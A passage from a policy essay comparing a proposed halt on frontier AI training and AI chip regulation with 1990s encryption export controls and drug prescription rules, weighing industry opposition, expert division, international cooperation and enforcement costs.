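Companies have much more money at stake in AI than they had in encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski cite $285.9 billion in private investment in American AI in 2025, which is hundreds of times the committee's minimum for the encryption market, even allowing for inflation. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest companies would fight a halt harder than they fought the export rules. Those rules mostly deprived software firms of one feature in products that people bought for other reasons, while a halt would forbid the leading AI companies to build better models, which is the core of their business. The MIRI team expects companies to lobby against a halt both in countries that had joined it, where foreign rivals could undercut them, and in countries that had not.

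Those companies may have fewer allies than the software industry had. Public opposition to new data centres is growing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an American survey in which opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, with opponents in both parties. People who don't want a data centre nearby may still oppose a halt, but they are unlikely to campaign alongside the companies that build them.

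Experts are also more divided than they were over encryption. In the 1990s the warnings came mainly from police and intelligence officials, while most independent cryptographers opposed the controls. Vermeer notes that AI researchers and developers often give the warnings themselves, and do so publicly. That helps the case for limits, but other researchers reject the warnings, and Vermeer wrote in 2024 that AI catastrophe scenarios were less detailed than those for nuclear war.

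The evidence on hacking has since become more concrete. In 2025 Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. These attacks make controls on hacking tools easier to justify, but they are much weaker evidence for MIRI's fear of human extinction.

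The benefits to users are harder to compare. Weak encryption made everyone's messages less safe at once, whereas people could keep using today's AI models during a halt and would lose only the better ones that companies would have built. Some of those better models would help people defend themselves. An Anthropic model has found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, which helps defenders if they can repair the flaws before attackers exploit them. If a rival country kept training, defenders in countries that had stopped would fall behind.

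The lower the government sets the limit on training, the more people lose something. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues give privacy as one reason to exempt consumer hardware, and they point out that no consumer, university laboratory or start-up would come near a threshold set above the largest training runs of the time. MIRI's ceiling is far lower. It would already forbid Marin, the open project that began at Stanford, so university researchers would have a reason to join the companies in opposing it. Limits on home computers would give every owner a reason to object.

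The United States would need fewer partners than it did in the 1990s, but China would have to be one of them. The 1996 committee observed that one country with weak controls was enough to produce a software competitor. The United States and China together have most of the computing power for frontier AI, and allies such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important steps in making chips. An agreement among these few countries could work without the consent of most other governments. The MIRI team thinks an American halt alone would probably fail because the country in second place would catch up and continue.

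Controls by one country also encourage others to build their own supply. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the power to deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. After the American order that shut down Claude Fable in June 2026, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. A joint halt would limit the United States and China equally, which might make it easier to accept than an American veto. But each would have to trust the other's inspectors while the United States is tightening its chip controls against China.

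### Eggs, milk and Xanax

Scott Alexander thinks critics greatly exaggerate how unusual AI chip rules would be. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he repeats a story, which he could not trace, about a Washington insider dealing with Silicon Valley. Whenever the insider suggested a rule, people in tech told him only a world dictatorship could enforce it. He would answer that the government had regulated eggs or milk that way for fifty years.

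Alexander mainly compares Plan A's rules for AI chips with the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. A month's supply still costs about $14, and companies keep bringing out new versions of such drugs. He admits that doctors and patients face a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. He guesses that Plan A's rules would raise AI chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year. He also guesses that the rules would move chipmaking from the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile for annoying regulation.

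A recent case supports him. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check who their customers and their customers' customers were, and how well they protected the chips from theft. Independent laboratories also had to test the chips' performance. Alexander, who follows the subject, did not remember hearing about any of it, let alone anyone calling it tyranny.

Vermeer takes a different lesson from encryption, warning governments to avoid policies that set national security against economic interests, because a country's economic strength is part of its security and rules need the agreement of the companies they bind. The January rules fit his advice as well as they fit Alexander's argument. They were part of a plan to let American companies sell certain chips to China, so companies that accepted more paperwork could sell those chips there in return.

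Alexander's estimate covers the cost of registering and inspecting chips, but not the revenue that AI companies would lose if governments forbade them to train better models. That loss would be limited under Plan A, because the ceiling on ability would rise gradually and companies could keep competing below it. Under MIRI's halt it would be very large, and Vermeer's warning would fully apply. Simple paperwork wouldn't make up for it, so governments would have to convince companies and voters that the danger was real.

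The comparison with medicines also assumes that some evasion is tolerable. People buy Xanax without a prescription, but the prescription system still works because one illegal purchase does not endanger everyone. A halt meant to prevent even one fatal model could not tolerate the same rate of evasion.

The comparison would also change if the limits reached home computers, because officials can inspect a few chip factories much as they inspect drug factories, but millions of PC owners are more like drug users. Alexander himself cites the American ban on cocaine as enforcement that did wider harm, through no-knock raids, street searches and the growth of drug cartels. Plan A tries to avoid this by regulating the manufacturers of consumer chips, so nobody would have to search homes.
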